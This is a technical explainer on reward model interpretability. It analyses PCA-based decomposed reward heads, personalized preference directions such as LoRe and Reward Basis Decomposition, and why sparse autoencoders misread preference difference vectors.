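Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair flips the sign of Δ, which leaves ΔΔᵀ, and therefore M, unchanged. Randomly reassigning every label in a dataset would give the same uncentred components with the same eigenvalues. These components show how responses vary, but contain no information about which response people preferred.

*From Weights to Words* compares options drawn independently from a collection, without labels, so M is exactly twice the covariance matrix of the options' embeddings. The two responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so the nearest equivalent for them is twice the covariance among responses to the same prompt.

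Centring makes the principal components depend on the labels, but unhelpfully. It lowers the variation along a unit vector u by (u·m)², where m is the mean difference vector, so it removes the most variation from the directions that best separate chosen from rejected responses on average.

The sign of a component is also arbitrary, since the data has the same variance along u and −u. Using a component as a scoring direction therefore requires going back to the labels to choose its sign. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, projects the positive and negative examples onto the component and flips it if the negative examples have the higher mean.

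### Each component as a reward head

Luo and colleagues turned the components into a reward-modelling method, Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs), which they released in February 2025 and published that July. DRMs are meant to account for differences in people's preferences, whereas an ordinary reward model uses a single head for everyone. If one component tracked humour and another scientific rigour, a developer could combine them differently for each user without training anything.

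The components come from PCA on the difference vectors of about 550,000 preference pairs, some labeled by people and others by GPT models. The PCA was done for three frozen backbones: two reward models, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM, and an ordinary instruction-tuned language model, gemma-2-9b-it. Each component u_i then served as a reward head, which gives a response with hidden state h the score u_i·h. Gemma-2B-RM's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, so it has 2,048 components, or 4,096 heads with both signs. The main experiments used the 50 components with the most variation and their negatives, for a total of 100 heads.

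Luo and colleagues tested the heads on RewardBench and on five categories from Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a set of preference pairs in which the better response depends on a stated context. For comparison, they trained a single head on each frozen backbone with the same 550,000 pairs. The table gives pairwise accuracy, with the index of the winning head in brackets, counting from 0.

| Test pairs | Gemma-2B-RM: trained head | Best of 100 | Llama3-8B-RM: trained head | Best of 100 |
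|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 0.733 | 0.735 (0) | 0.862 | 0.869 (0) |
| Chat | 0.944 | 0.950 (0) | 0.983 | 0.986 (0) |
| Chat Hard | 0.467 | 0.660 (3) | 0.684 | 0.695 (3) |
| Safety | 0.759 | 0.745 (0, 8) | 0.868 | 0.886 (0) |
| Reasoning | 0.759 | 0.821 (32) | 0.912 | 0.923 (0) |
| RPR, overall | 0.714 | 0.735 (0) | 0.853 | 0.839 (0) |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 (9, 26) | 0.719 | 0.899 (10) |
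| Narrative | 0.662 | 0.825 (12) | 0.838 | 0.912 (5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 (12) | 0.875 | 0.981 (37) |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 (34) | 0.940 | 0.964 (0) |
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 (9) | 0.893 | 0.952 (7, 37) |

The best component and the trained head have about equal overall accuracy. On Gemma-2B-RM, their RewardBench accuracies differ by 0.002, well within sampling error. For Llama3-8B-RM, the paper gives the trained head's RewardBench accuracy as 0.862 in one table and 0.871 in another, so the best component's 0.869 could be slightly higher or lower. The striking results are in single categories, especially humour on Gemma-2B-RM, where head 9 ranks 96 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the trained head.

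### Picking the best of 100

The two kinds of column aren't comparable, because one gives the accuracy of the trained head, which is fixed, while the other gives the highest of 100 heads' accuracies on the same test pairs. Some heads do well on a small subset by luck, and taking the maximum favors them. The RPR subsets are small, since the published accuracies fit sizes between 80 and 104 pairs, 441 in total. If those sizes are right, the best head's overall lead on RPR for Gemma-2B-RM (0.735 against 0.714) amounts to nine pairs.

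Choosing the best of many heads inflates its measured accuracy through luck. The humour accuracies are consistent with a set of 84 pairs, on which a head that performs at chance would average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points. The best of 100 such heads, made from 50 unrelated directions and both signs of each, would score about 64 per cent on average, even if none carried information about humour. Selection also inflates the scores of better heads. If ten heads each had a true accuracy of 80 per cent and made independent errors, the best would score about 87 per cent on average.

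An accuracy of 0.964 is far higher than this kind of luck can produce, so head 9 does separate the humour pairs. Smaller leads, such as 0.885 against 0.817 for linguistic creativity, are less certain. The usual remedy is to choose the head on one set of pairs and measure its accuracy on another, as Eldagla and colleagues do with the directions they fit to labels. The best of 100 random directions on the same subsets would also be a useful baseline, but Luo and colleagues report random directions only after a further step that reweights them. *MiCRo* (2025), a later method that trains a mixture of heads, also reports the accuracy of the best-performing heads for its first stage, so the same caution applies.

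Even an accuracy that holds up after accounting for selection is limited evidence of what the model rewards. If the chosen response in nearly every humour pair is the funnier one, any component that separates funny text from sober text will rank the pairs well with one of its two signs. Head 9's accuracy would then show only that funny and sober responses lie far apart along one direction in Gemma-2B-RM. Whether the model gives funny responses higher scores depends on the angle between that direction and w. Luo and colleagues note that they didn't examine what each head responds to, so a name like "the humour head" would rest only on accuracy in the humour subset.

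### Reweighting the heads for a new user

To serve a particular user, Luo and colleagues combine the 100 heads with a method from *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024). It keeps one backbone with many small heads and weights the heads by how well they fit a few labelled examples. This is cheap, as 100 heads add only 0.03 per cent to the parameters of a two-billion-parameter Gemma backbone. Head i gets the weight

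k_i = e^(−L_i) / (e^(−L_1) + … + e^(−L_100)),

where L_i is the head's average Bradley–Terry loss on the examples. The combined head is the weighted sum of the 100 directions.

Luo and colleagues used five labelled pairs from each RPR category and 15 from each RewardBench category, and repeated the procedure with 20 different samples. They did the same with 100 random directions in place of the components. The table gives the overall accuracies.

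| Backbone and test | Trained single head | Random heads (uniform) | Random heads (Gaussian) | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM, RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-2B-RM, RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| Llama3-8B-RM, RPR | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Llama3-8B-RM, RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| gemma-2-9b-it, RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | not reported | 0.796 |
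| gemma-2-9b-it, RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | not reported | 0.830 |

The components rank first in every row of the table. They also reduce the doubt about selection, because reweighting them on only five pairs gives a humour accuracy of 0.975 on Gemma-2B-RM, higher than the best single head.

Much of the gain over the trained head does not come from PCA. On Gemma-2B-RM, random directions score 0.848 on RPR. They achieve about 70 per cent of the components' gain over the trained head there, and about two thirds of it on RewardBench. The trained head is also at a disadvantage because it has never had any examples from the category. On Llama3-8B-RM, the RewardBench gain comes entirely from Chat Hard, which rises from 0.684 to 0.755 while the other three categories fall slightly.

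On gemma-2-9b-it, the components beat the trained head by about 9 per cent on RewardBench and 7 per cent on RPR, in relative terms. The paper's text gives these gains as 7.8 and 26 per cent, which match the components' lead over the random heads instead (0.830 against 0.770, and 0.796 against 0.630).

The formula for the weights suggests why the components beat random directions despite containing so little information about preferences. Every component appears with both signs, so its net weight in the sum is the weight of u_i minus the weight of −u_i. If the projections u_i·Δ are small, the losses for u_i and −u_i are about log 2 − u_i·a/2 and log 2 + u_i·a/2, where a is the average difference vector of the labelled examples. The net weight is then roughly proportional to u_i·a, so the combined head is roughly proportional to the projection of a onto the span of the 50 components.

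On this reading, the preference comes from the five labelled pairs, and PCA filters out noise. An average over five pairs in 2,048 dimensions is noisy, and restricting it to the 50 directions in which responses differ most removes much of that noise. Random directions work less well as a filter because they keep an arbitrary part of the average. Luo and colleagues found that with only three labelled pairs, accuracy was unstable and using fewer heads could help, which fits this account. With more pairs, using more heads helped, up to about 100 heads.

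The same calculation helps interpret another of their results. They correlated the weights from different categories on Gemma-2B-RM and found correlations of about 0.87 between narrative and both humour and linguistic creativity, but −0.46 between scientific rigour and RewardBench's Chat pairs. They suggest that rigour may conflict with other preferences. If the weights mostly reflect average difference vectors, the correlations show which categories have chosen and rejected responses that differ in similar ways. A negative correlation could come from how people wrote the test pairs as easily as from a conflict between preferences.

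### Does preference learning lead to principal components?

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using PCA. They take a head w trained on centred difference vectors, with a penalty λ|w|² on its squared length, where λ is positive. At the best w the gradient is zero, which means

average of (1 − σ(w·Δ))Δ = 2λw.

When x is small, 1 − σ(x) is close to ½ + cx for some constant c. The ½ multiplies the average of Δ, which is zero after centring, so this leaves cMw = 2λw. That is the eigenvector equation for M, and the paper concludes that the learned head approximately lines up with a principal component under certain conditions. It also says that preference learning and PCA aren't equivalent.

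The argument never gives the sign of c. The logistic function rises with slope ¼ at zero, so 1 − σ(x) ≈ ½ − x/4 and c is −¼. The equation becomes

Mw = −8λw.

M has no negative eigenvalues because the variation along a direction is an average of squares. So the only solution is w = 0, a head that gives every response the same score.

The conclusion holds without the approximation. Because log σ is concave, the average of log σ(w·Δ) is never higher than log σ of the average w·Δ. Centring the data makes the average w·Δ zero, so the average of log σ(w·Δ) is at most log σ(0) = −log 2, which w = 0 achieves. Centring makes the total amount by which any direction favours chosen responses equal the total amount by which it favours rejected ones. An error raises the Bradley–Terry loss more than an equally large success lowers it, so the loss is lowest when the head has no preference.

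The paper first fixes the length of w at 1, which rules out w = 0. For small projections, the average log-likelihood is then −log 2 minus one eighth of the variation along w, so it is highest along the principal component with the least variation. In the formatting example, the centred vectors are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). A head along formatting has an average loss of about 1.55, compared with log 2, or about 0.69, for a head along correctness.

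Keeping the mean gives a more sensible answer. The term with ½ no longer vanishes, and the condition becomes m/2 − Mw/4 − 2λw = 0, so

w = 2(M + 8λI)⁻¹m,

where I is the identity matrix. Along component u_i, the head has the weight 2(u_i·m) / (v_i + 8λ). If the average difference has no part along a component, the head puts no weight on it, however large the variation. And if two components have equal shares of the average difference, the one with more variation gets less weight. PCA ranks them the other way round. With a strong penalty, w is nearly parallel to m. In the formatting example m is (0, 1), and λ = 1/8 gives w = (0, 1), the correctness direction.

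In this approximation, all the information about preferences is in the mean that centring removes. The formula holds only for small score gaps. At a gap of 1, the linear approximation to 1 − σ gives 0.25 and the true value is 0.27, but at a gap of 3 it gives −0.25 and the true value is 0.05. The formula therefore describes a head early in training or under a strong penalty, but not a finished model like Skywork's, with average gaps above 4. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) supports the early-training case by showing that a logistic classifier starting from zero takes its first gradient step exactly along the mean difference.

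No one appears to have published a reply to the paper's derivation. Sun and van der Schaar present the method in their survey, write out the centring, and describe the first head as the one that aligns with majority preference. They do not examine the derivation, and Sun is also an author of the paper.

Im and Li also compared the mean difference with PCA experimentally, on a different task. They added a direction to the hidden states of a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model to push its answers towards a behaviour such as refusal or willingness to accept correction. For all seven behaviours, the mean of the differences worked better than their first principal component. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was between 62 and 90 per cent with the mean and between 32 and 68 per cent with the component. For willingness to accept correction, their plots show the positive and negative examples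 varying at nearly right angles to the component. Steering a language model is different from reading a reward model, but PCA fails here for the same reason as in the formatting example, which is that the largest variation isn't the relevant one.

### Why the first component can still predict preferences

Head 0 ranks about as many pairs correctly as a trained head does, and Luo and colleagues take this as support for their argument. Since PCA makes so little use of the labels, the most likely explanation for this accuracy is the earlier training of the backbone.

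When developers train a whole reward model, the loss also affects the hidden states. Its gradient with respect to h_c is −(1 − σ(w·Δ))w, and its gradient with respect to h_r has the opposite sign. Training therefore pushes the backbone to move the hidden states of chosen responses along w and those of rejected responses in the opposite direction. Over many pairs, this spreads the hidden states out along w, and the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring responses may become one of the largest differences between them, large enough for PCA to find.

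In the formatting example, suppose that training increases the correctness difference to 5 in half of the pairs and 15 in the rest, and that this split is unrelated to formatting. The variation along correctness is then 125, against 9 along formatting. Centring lowers the variation along correctness to 25, which is still larger than that along formatting. The first component is therefore correctness with or without centring, and given the right sign, it ranks every pair correctly.

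On this account, the information about preferences came from the labels used to train the backbone, before anyone ran PCA. Shuffling the labels of the 550,000 pairs would not change the uncentred first component, so its accuracy would also stay the same once someone had chosen its sign. The accuracy of head 0 is then evidence about the backbone, and doesn't show that PCA can learn preferences from pairs.

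Luo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and there is at least one alternative. If the data often pair a strong model's response with a weak model's, overall quality could be the largest difference even in a language model without reward training. The head-by-head results cover only the two reward models, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. It would help to run the same PCA on the language model that a reward model started from, and to measure the cosine between u_1 and w before and after reward training.

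## Directions fitted to the preference labels

PCA hardly uses the preference labels, so to find out what people preferred, we need a direction fitted to those labels. The simplest is the mean difference vector m, which is the average hidden state of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. It requires no optimisation, and it ranks a new pair correctly when m·Δ is positive.

A logistic fit instead finds the direction v with the lowest average Bradley–Terry loss, as in training a new reward head on a frozen backbone. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that fits v to individual hidden states, labelled 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. This variant has to separate good responses from bad ones across all prompts at once, while a fit to differences only has to separate them within each prompt. The distinction doesn't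 affect the mean direction, because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the mean positive and mean negative states.

The mean difference can misrank many pairs. Suppose the chosen response always leads by 1 in correctness, but leads by 4 in formatting in half of the pairs and trails by 2 in the other half. With formatting as the first coordinate, the difference vectors are (4, 1) and (−2, 1), and their mean is (1, 1). Projecting onto this mean gives the second kind of pair a gap of −1, so half the data is misranked. A logistic fit converges to the direction (0, 1), which ranks every pair correctly. This direction gives formatting no weight because the lead in formatting varies so much that its average predicts individual pairs poorly.

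Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix corrects for this variation. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, proves that the corrected direction matches the logistic direction if data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance. Sometimes the two directions are close even without the correction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), their average cosine was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model, but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the positive and negative examples overlapped more.

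### A separate direction for each person

Both methods produce one direction for everyone, although people disagree about what makes a good answer. Fitting 4,096 numbers to each person isn't feasible when a person has labelled only a few dozen pairs. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues fit only K weights per person, one for each shared direction. If the shared directions are the columns of a matrix V, and a_u holds the weights of person u, the score that this person would give a response is

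r_u = h·(V a_u).

Training adjusts V and all the weights together to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged first within each person and then across people. For a new person, V stays fixed and only the K weights need fitting. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* also writes each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards, and infers the weights from about ten responses.

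LoRe's weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so with K = 1 everyone has the same direction. Representing two people with opposite tastes takes at least two columns, one pointing each way.

LoRe works well when people's preferences are mixtures of a few reward functions. Bose and colleagues simulated users whose preferences were weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. When these users differed most, LoRe ranked 93.8 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 86.4 per cent for a single Bradley–Terry direction. Its lead was smaller with 40 real raters of Reddit summaries, at 66.5 per cent compared with 63.7 per cent. The published lead on PRISM is 8.5 points, but the formatting fault in the released code makes that figure unreliable.

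### Splitting the shared part from the personal part

A person's LoRe weights mix what most people like with what is peculiar to that person. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method of Eldagla and colleagues, separates the two by writing a_u = p + q_u, where p is the same for everyone and q_u belongs to person u. Training minimises

average of −log σ(Δ·V(p + q_u)) + λ_p |Vp|² + λ_q × average over people of |Vq_u|².

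The first average runs over all pairs, so people with more pairs have more influence. The other two terms penalize the squared lengths of the shared direction Vp and the personal directions Vq_u. The weights can have either sign, so the model can represent a person who dislikes what others like even when K = 1.

Only the penalties determine the split between p and the q_u, because adding a vector to p and subtracting it from every q_u changes no prediction. If we hold each person's total direction fixed and minimise the penalties, the shared direction is λ_q / (λ_p + λ_q) times the average of everyone's directions. Eldagla and colleagues chose λ_p = 0.01 and λ_q = 10 on validation data, which makes this factor 0.999, so at the optimum Vp is almost exactly that average.

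The individual columns of V have no meaning of their own, so there is no basis for naming them one by one. For example, a person with weights (2, 1) on columns c_1 and c_2 has the direction 2c_1 + c_2. Replacing c_1 with c_1 + c_2 and changing the weights to (2, −1) gives 2(c_1 + c_2) − c_2, which is the same direction, so all the scores and penalties stay the same too. In general, for any invertible matrix R, the columns VR with weights R⁻¹a_u fit exactly as well as V with a_u. A suitable R can give a column almost any cosine with, say, a direction for politeness.

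Such changes do not affect Vp, the space that the columns span, or each person's direction V(p + q_u). LoRe's constraints on the weights rule out most of these changes, so its columns are better determined, though that doesn't make them interpretable.

### Accuracy on PRISM and Community Alignment

Eldagla and colleagues fitted these directions to hidden states from the Skywork model, using all 1,029 participants in PRISM's training split and 200 from Community Alignment. The table gives each direction's accuracy on held-out pairs, for a single split of each dataset, and its cosine with the model's own head w.

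| Direction | PRISM accuracy | Community Alignment accuracy | Cosine with w (PRISM, Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head w | 0.590 | 0.636 | 1, 1 |
| Mean difference m | 0.591 | 0.638 | 0.43, 0.45 |
| Logistic fit | 0.576 | 0.649 | not reported |
| RBD shared direction Vp | 0.633 | 0.705 | 0.012, 0.055 |
| Vp without its part along w | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0, 0 |

The shared direction is the most accurate on both datasets, but its 0.705 on Community Alignment is probably too high. In a separate set of runs on that dataset, with five random seeds and several values of K, RBD beat the head by an average of 0.030, with a standard deviation of 0.004, which puts its accuracy at about 0.67. A fit to 941 participants reached 0.68. The lead of 0.069 in the table is far outside the spread of the repeated runs, and Eldagla and colleagues don't explain why. A cautious estimate of the lead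 over the logistic fit on Community Alignment is 0.02 to 0.06. PRISM has no repeated runs to compare with.

With the formatting corrected, LoRe did worse than the unmodified head on Community Alignment. It ranked 99.5 per cent of its training pairs correctly but only 61 per cent of the test pairs, so it had mostly memorised the training data. RBD ranked 72.5 per cent of the training pairs and 67 per cent of the test pairs correctly. With K = 1, which gives it less capacity to memorise, LoRe came within 0.004 of the head.

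### The personal terms added nothing measurable

Setting every q_u to zero gives everyone the same direction. On Community Alignment, this changed accuracy by 0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across runs. Weakening the penalty on the personal terms didn't help, and neither did restricting the comparison to the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

Personal terms were no more useful for new people. Eldagla and colleagues fitted V and p to 140 people, then learned only q_u for each of 60 others. For those 60, the shared direction alone had an accuracy of 0.666, compared with 0.638 for the head, so it carried over to people it had not been fitted to. Adding the personal terms lowered accuracy to 0.654 with five pairs per person and 0.661 with 50, which suggests that they mostly fitted noise.

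The result could mean that the method can't detect personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 simulated users with different likes and dislikes among ten traits. For 37 per cent of the response pairs, at least two users disagreed about which response was better. A single direction for all users ranked 52 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, while directions fitted to each user ranked 91 per cent correctly. The same data confirm the point about negative weights. With K = 1, RBD reached 0.890 and LoRe 0.509, barely better than guessing, but with K = 2 LoRe reached 0.888.

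They also planted preferences in the real PRISM vectors. They chose a direction, removed each pair's existing difference along it, and added a new difference with opposite signs for two groups of users. Overall accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. Using a separate direction for each user reached 0.88, compared with 0.57 for a single direction shared by all users.

These controls show that RBD can detect a planted signal, but it may still be too weak to detect real differences in taste. In the simulation, the labels came from a linear rule applied to the same hidden states, exactly as RBD assumes, yet RBD matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction. The weakest signal planted in PRISM was half as long as a typical difference vector. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical difference vector has a component of only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction, so the planted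 signal was about 32 times larger than that component. Real differences in taste may be much fainter, or may not be linear in these hidden states. The people in PRISM surely disagree with one another, but about 15 pairs per person may be too few to show how.

### Why the shared direction beats a plain logistic fit

The shared direction, Vp, is itself a single fixed direction, although Eldagla and colleagues write that no single fixed direction does as well. Without the personal terms, RBD scores a response by its dot product with one vector of 4,096 numbers, as a logistic fit does. A logistic fit could therefore, in principle, find any direction that RBD can. The difference in performance must come from how each method finds its direction.

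Regularisation, meaning a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers small, is the most likely explanation. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a formula for how it works in least-squares regression. Along each principal component of the data, the fitted weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a component with tiny variance can get an enormous weight from a tiny chance covariance. Suppose we fit 10,000 difference vectors to a target of 1 for every pair. A component unrelated to preference still has a small average by chance, about 1 per cent of its typical size. If its typical size is 1, it gets a weight of about 0.01. If its typical size is 0.01, it gets a weight of about 1.

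Each of these useless components adds an error of about 0.01 to the scores, because a large weight multiplies a small coordinate. Together, 4,000 of them add an error of about 0.63, which is large next to a target of 1. A penalty shrinks the weights most for the components with the smallest coordinates. As the penalty grows, the fitted direction moves closer to the direction of the covariance with the target, which for difference vectors is m.

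Emneby and colleagues prove this only for least squares, but the small-gap formula for a Bradley–Terry head has the same form, with 8λ added to the variation instead of λ/n. With RBD's λ_p of 0.01, the penalty halves the weight of a component whose variation is 0.08 and has little effect on components with much larger variation.

The accuracies are consistent with this account. The logistic fit beats the mean on Community Alignment, which has about 27,000 training pairs, judging by the size of its test set. It does worse than the mean on PRISM, which probably has about 16,000 pairs and therefore larger chance covariances. The shared direction beats both the logistic fit and the mean, as expected from a well-chosen penalty between the two extremes.

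Optimisation may also contribute. RBD stops training when the loss on validation pairs levels off, and stopping early limits overfitting much as a penalty does. It also learns V and p as separate factors, which changes the path that gradient descent takes. The personal terms may also absorb some individual quirks during training and leave a cleaner shared direction, although their heavy penalty limits how much they can absorb. The obvious test is a plain logistic fit with its penalty and stopping point tuned on the same validation pairs. If that fit performed as well as the shared direction, the more complicated model would be unnecessary on these datasets.

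### When perpendicular directions agree

The cosines in the table look hard to reconcile with the accuracies. On PRISM, the cosine between the shared direction and w is 0.012, no larger than expected from a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. But the scores from the two directions have a correlation of 0.63 on PRISM and 0.75 on Community Alignment.

There is no contradiction, because a cosine depends only on the two directions, while a correlation between scores also depends on the vectors they score. For directions v and w, the score correlation is

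vᵀCw / √(vᵀCv · wᵀCw),

where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The top is the covariance between the two sets of scores, and the bottom is the product of their standard deviations. If the vectors vary equally in every direction, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the cosine.

In two dimensions, take w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), which are at right angles. Suppose the difference vectors are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), in equal numbers. The scores are 4, 2, −2 and −4 along w, and 2, 4, −4 and −2 along v. Their signs match, so the two directions rank every pair the same way. C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the formula gives (9 − 1) / √(10 × 10) = 0.8. The directions differ only in the sign of their second coordinate, and the difference vectors vary less in that coordinate than in the first.

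Two directions can also be nearly parallel and still give negatively correlated scores. For example, (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 900 and 1, the correlation between the scores is −0.8.

As in these examples, hidden states vary much more along some dimensions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) puts the effective number of dimensions in its data at fewer than 100 out of 8,192. The other dimensions barely affect any score, but the cosine gives them the same weight as the rest. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested how much this matters in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. They fitted logistic directions on 24 text datasets and measured how well each direction classified the other datasets. They then used both measures to compare each direction with the one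 fitted to the target dataset. The score correlation, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained at least 93 per cent of the variation in performance in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6 per cent.

Cosines are especially likely to mislead for fits with little or no penalty, because noise gives these fits large weights in the dimensions that matter least. This would explain why m has a cosine of more than 0.4 with w, while the more accurate shared direction has a cosine near zero.

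The last row of the table shows that a small overlap can matter a lot. On Community Alignment, the part of Vp along w makes up only 0.3 per cent of its squared length. Eldagla and colleagues report that removing this part doesn't change the accuracy, but in their own figures accuracy falls from 0.705 to 0.663, and the score correlation with the head falls from 0.75 to 0.08. By the formula, this requires the standard deviation of the difference vectors to be about 19 times as large along w as along the rest of Vp. On PRISM the ratio is about 10, and removing the overlap matters less, since accuracy stays at 0.629 and the correlation at 0.55. One would expect large variation along w if reward training spreads responses out in that direction, but the difference vectors may also vary unusually little along the rest of Vp.

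Even with a correlation of 0.63, the two scores disagree on many pairs. If they follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the share of pairs that both rank the same way is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. This gives 72 per cent agreement for PRISM and 77 per cent for Community Alignment. The shared direction would have to be right on about 58 per cent of the disputed PRISM pairs and 65 per cent of the disputed Community Alignment pairs to account for its lead. Even random directions can produce noticeably correlated scores when a few components dominate the variation, so a score correlation of 0.63 is less remarkable than a cosine of 0.63 would be.

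### How stable the shared direction is

Eldagla and colleagues trained from ten random seeds and got almost the same shared direction each time, with cosines of 0.9999 after 10,000 training steps. After only 1,500 steps, the average cosine was 0.82, although accuracy was already within 0.002 of its final value. Across five splits into training and test pairs, the average cosine was 0.86, but the training sets overlapped.

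In a harder test, Eldagla and colleagues split 941 participants from Community Alignment into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92. The first half's direction ranked 67.0 per cent of the second half's test pairs correctly, and the second half's own direction ranked 67.2 per cent correctly. The shared direction therefore ranks responses stably, although the vector itself depends heavily on who is in the sample.

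This limits what one can learn from the vector itself. The cosine between the shared direction and a direction for confidence or formatting could change a lot with a new sample of people, even if the new shared direction ranked responses almost identically. Correlating responses' scores along the shared direction with their scores along the confidence or formatting direction would be safer.

Directions fitted to different datasets also rank responses differently. The PRISM and Community Alignment directions have a cosine of 0.03, and their scores have a correlation of 0.61. The PRISM direction picks the preferred response in 59.8 per cent of Community Alignment pairs, fewer than the original head does. It evidently depends partly on features specific to PRISM's participants, prompts or responses.

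### People's preferences and the model's score

A direction fitted to human labels describes which differences between hidden states go with human preference, not how the model scores responses. It can only find qualities that the backbone represents linearly. The vector w already describes the model's scoring exactly, so fitting a direction to the model's own rankings would only estimate w.

On PRISM, the shared direction predicts the labels better than w does from the same hidden states. So the Skywork backbone contains information about these people's preferences that its head doesn't use or weights differently. A developer could improve the predictions for this population by replacing only the head.

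In an ordinary language model, finding out which direction the model uses requires an experiment. Emneby and colleagues fitted directions that predict people's birth years from the hidden states of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, then swapped the part of the hidden state along each direction between two people. The direction fitted without a penalty predicted the years best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along it had no effect on the decade the model gave. With a suitable penalty, the swap roughly halved the error between the model's answer and the other person's decade. *The Geometry of Truth* reports a similar pattern for truth directions. Mean differences and logistic fits classified statements about equally well, but shifting hidden states along the mean difference changed the model's answers more in seven of eight comparisons.

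No such experiment is needed for a reward model's final hidden state h, because the effect on the score can be calculated. Moving h one unit along the shared direction changes the score by the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and that direction. On PRISM, this is about 1 per cent of the change from moving h the same distance along w, even though the shared direction predicts people's choices better than w does.

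## Sparse autoencoders applied to differences

The shared direction fitted to PRISM predicts people's choices fairly well, but it is a list of 4,096 numbers that don't show which qualities people liked. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help, because many directions in its dictionary correspond to something recognisable, such as refusals or computer code. If a difference vector is mostly a sum of a few dictionary directions, we can describe how the two responses differ by naming those directions.

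Researchers have combined dictionaries with preference pairs in three ways:

- **Subtracting encodings.** Encode each response with an SAE trained on single texts, then subtract the rejected response's feature strengths from the chosen one's.
- **Training on differences.** Train a new SAE on the difference vectors themselves, so that each feature is a way in which two responses can differ.
- **Comparing with w.** Take the dot product of each dictionary direction with the reward head, which needs no pairs at all.

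Putting Δ directly into an SAE trained on single texts gives a different result from encoding each text and subtracting the encodings, and usually gives the wrong one.

### Encoding a difference is not subtracting two encodings

Suppose a toy SAE has three features, each depending on one coordinate of a three-dimensional hidden state. The encoder adds the offsets (−2, 3, 0) to the hidden state and then sets negative entries to zero.

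| Input | Vector | Feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | (5, −3, 1) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Rejected response | (4, −3, 4) | (2, 0, 4) |
| Difference between the two encodings | – | (1, 0, −3) |
| Δ put through the encoder | (1, 0, −3) | (0, 3, 0) |

In the subtracted encodings, the chosen response has a little more of feature 1 and much less of feature 3. Encoding Δ activates only feature 2, which is not active on either response.

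The encoder gives the wrong value for all three features. Feature 1's offset of −2 acts as a threshold that both responses pass but their difference doesn't. Feature 2's offset of 3 cancels a −3 that both hidden states contain. Subtraction removes the −3 from Δ, so the offset alone activates the feature. Feature 3 has a negative difference, which the encoder replaces with zero.

Swapping the labels also shows the problem. The swap should only reverse the signs, as it does for the subtracted encodings, which become (−1, 0, 3). But −Δ encodes to (0, 3, 3), so feature 2 keeps the same strength and feature 3 now appears as well.

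Subtracting encodings has a clear algebraic meaning. The decoder adds the same offset b_d to both reconstructions, so it cancels, leaving

Δ = Σ (f_i(h_c) − f_i(h_r)) d_i + (e_c − e_r),

where e_c and e_r are the parts of the two hidden states that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Both problems in a real model

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found the same faults in a two-billion-parameter Gemma language model. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Theirs was the mean difference vector over 340 pairs of prompts, where one answer in each pair showed more willingness to accept correction than the other. They encoded it with a public SAE for layer 14.

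As a control, they also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no information, so any active features must come from the encoder's offsets. The result was almost the same as for the steering vector. The most active feature, number 4888, had a strength of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, and four of the top five features were the same. Interpreting the steering vector by looking up those features would therefore mostly describe the encoder's offsets.

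Hidden states in this model have a large negative part along feature 4888 whatever the text, and the encoder has an offset of 86.2 to cancel it. Subtracting one hidden state from another removes that constant part. The resulting steering vector was also much shorter than a typical hidden state, but making it ten times longer doesn't restore the missing part.

Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative prompts, so about half should have a negative coefficient in the difference. The encoder can't produce these coefficients because it can't output negative numbers.

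A missing negative coefficient can also appear as a positive coefficient on a different feature. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, so subtracting 14004 from a vector is similar to adding 3517. The encoder therefore gave feature 3517 a positive coefficient, although that feature was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

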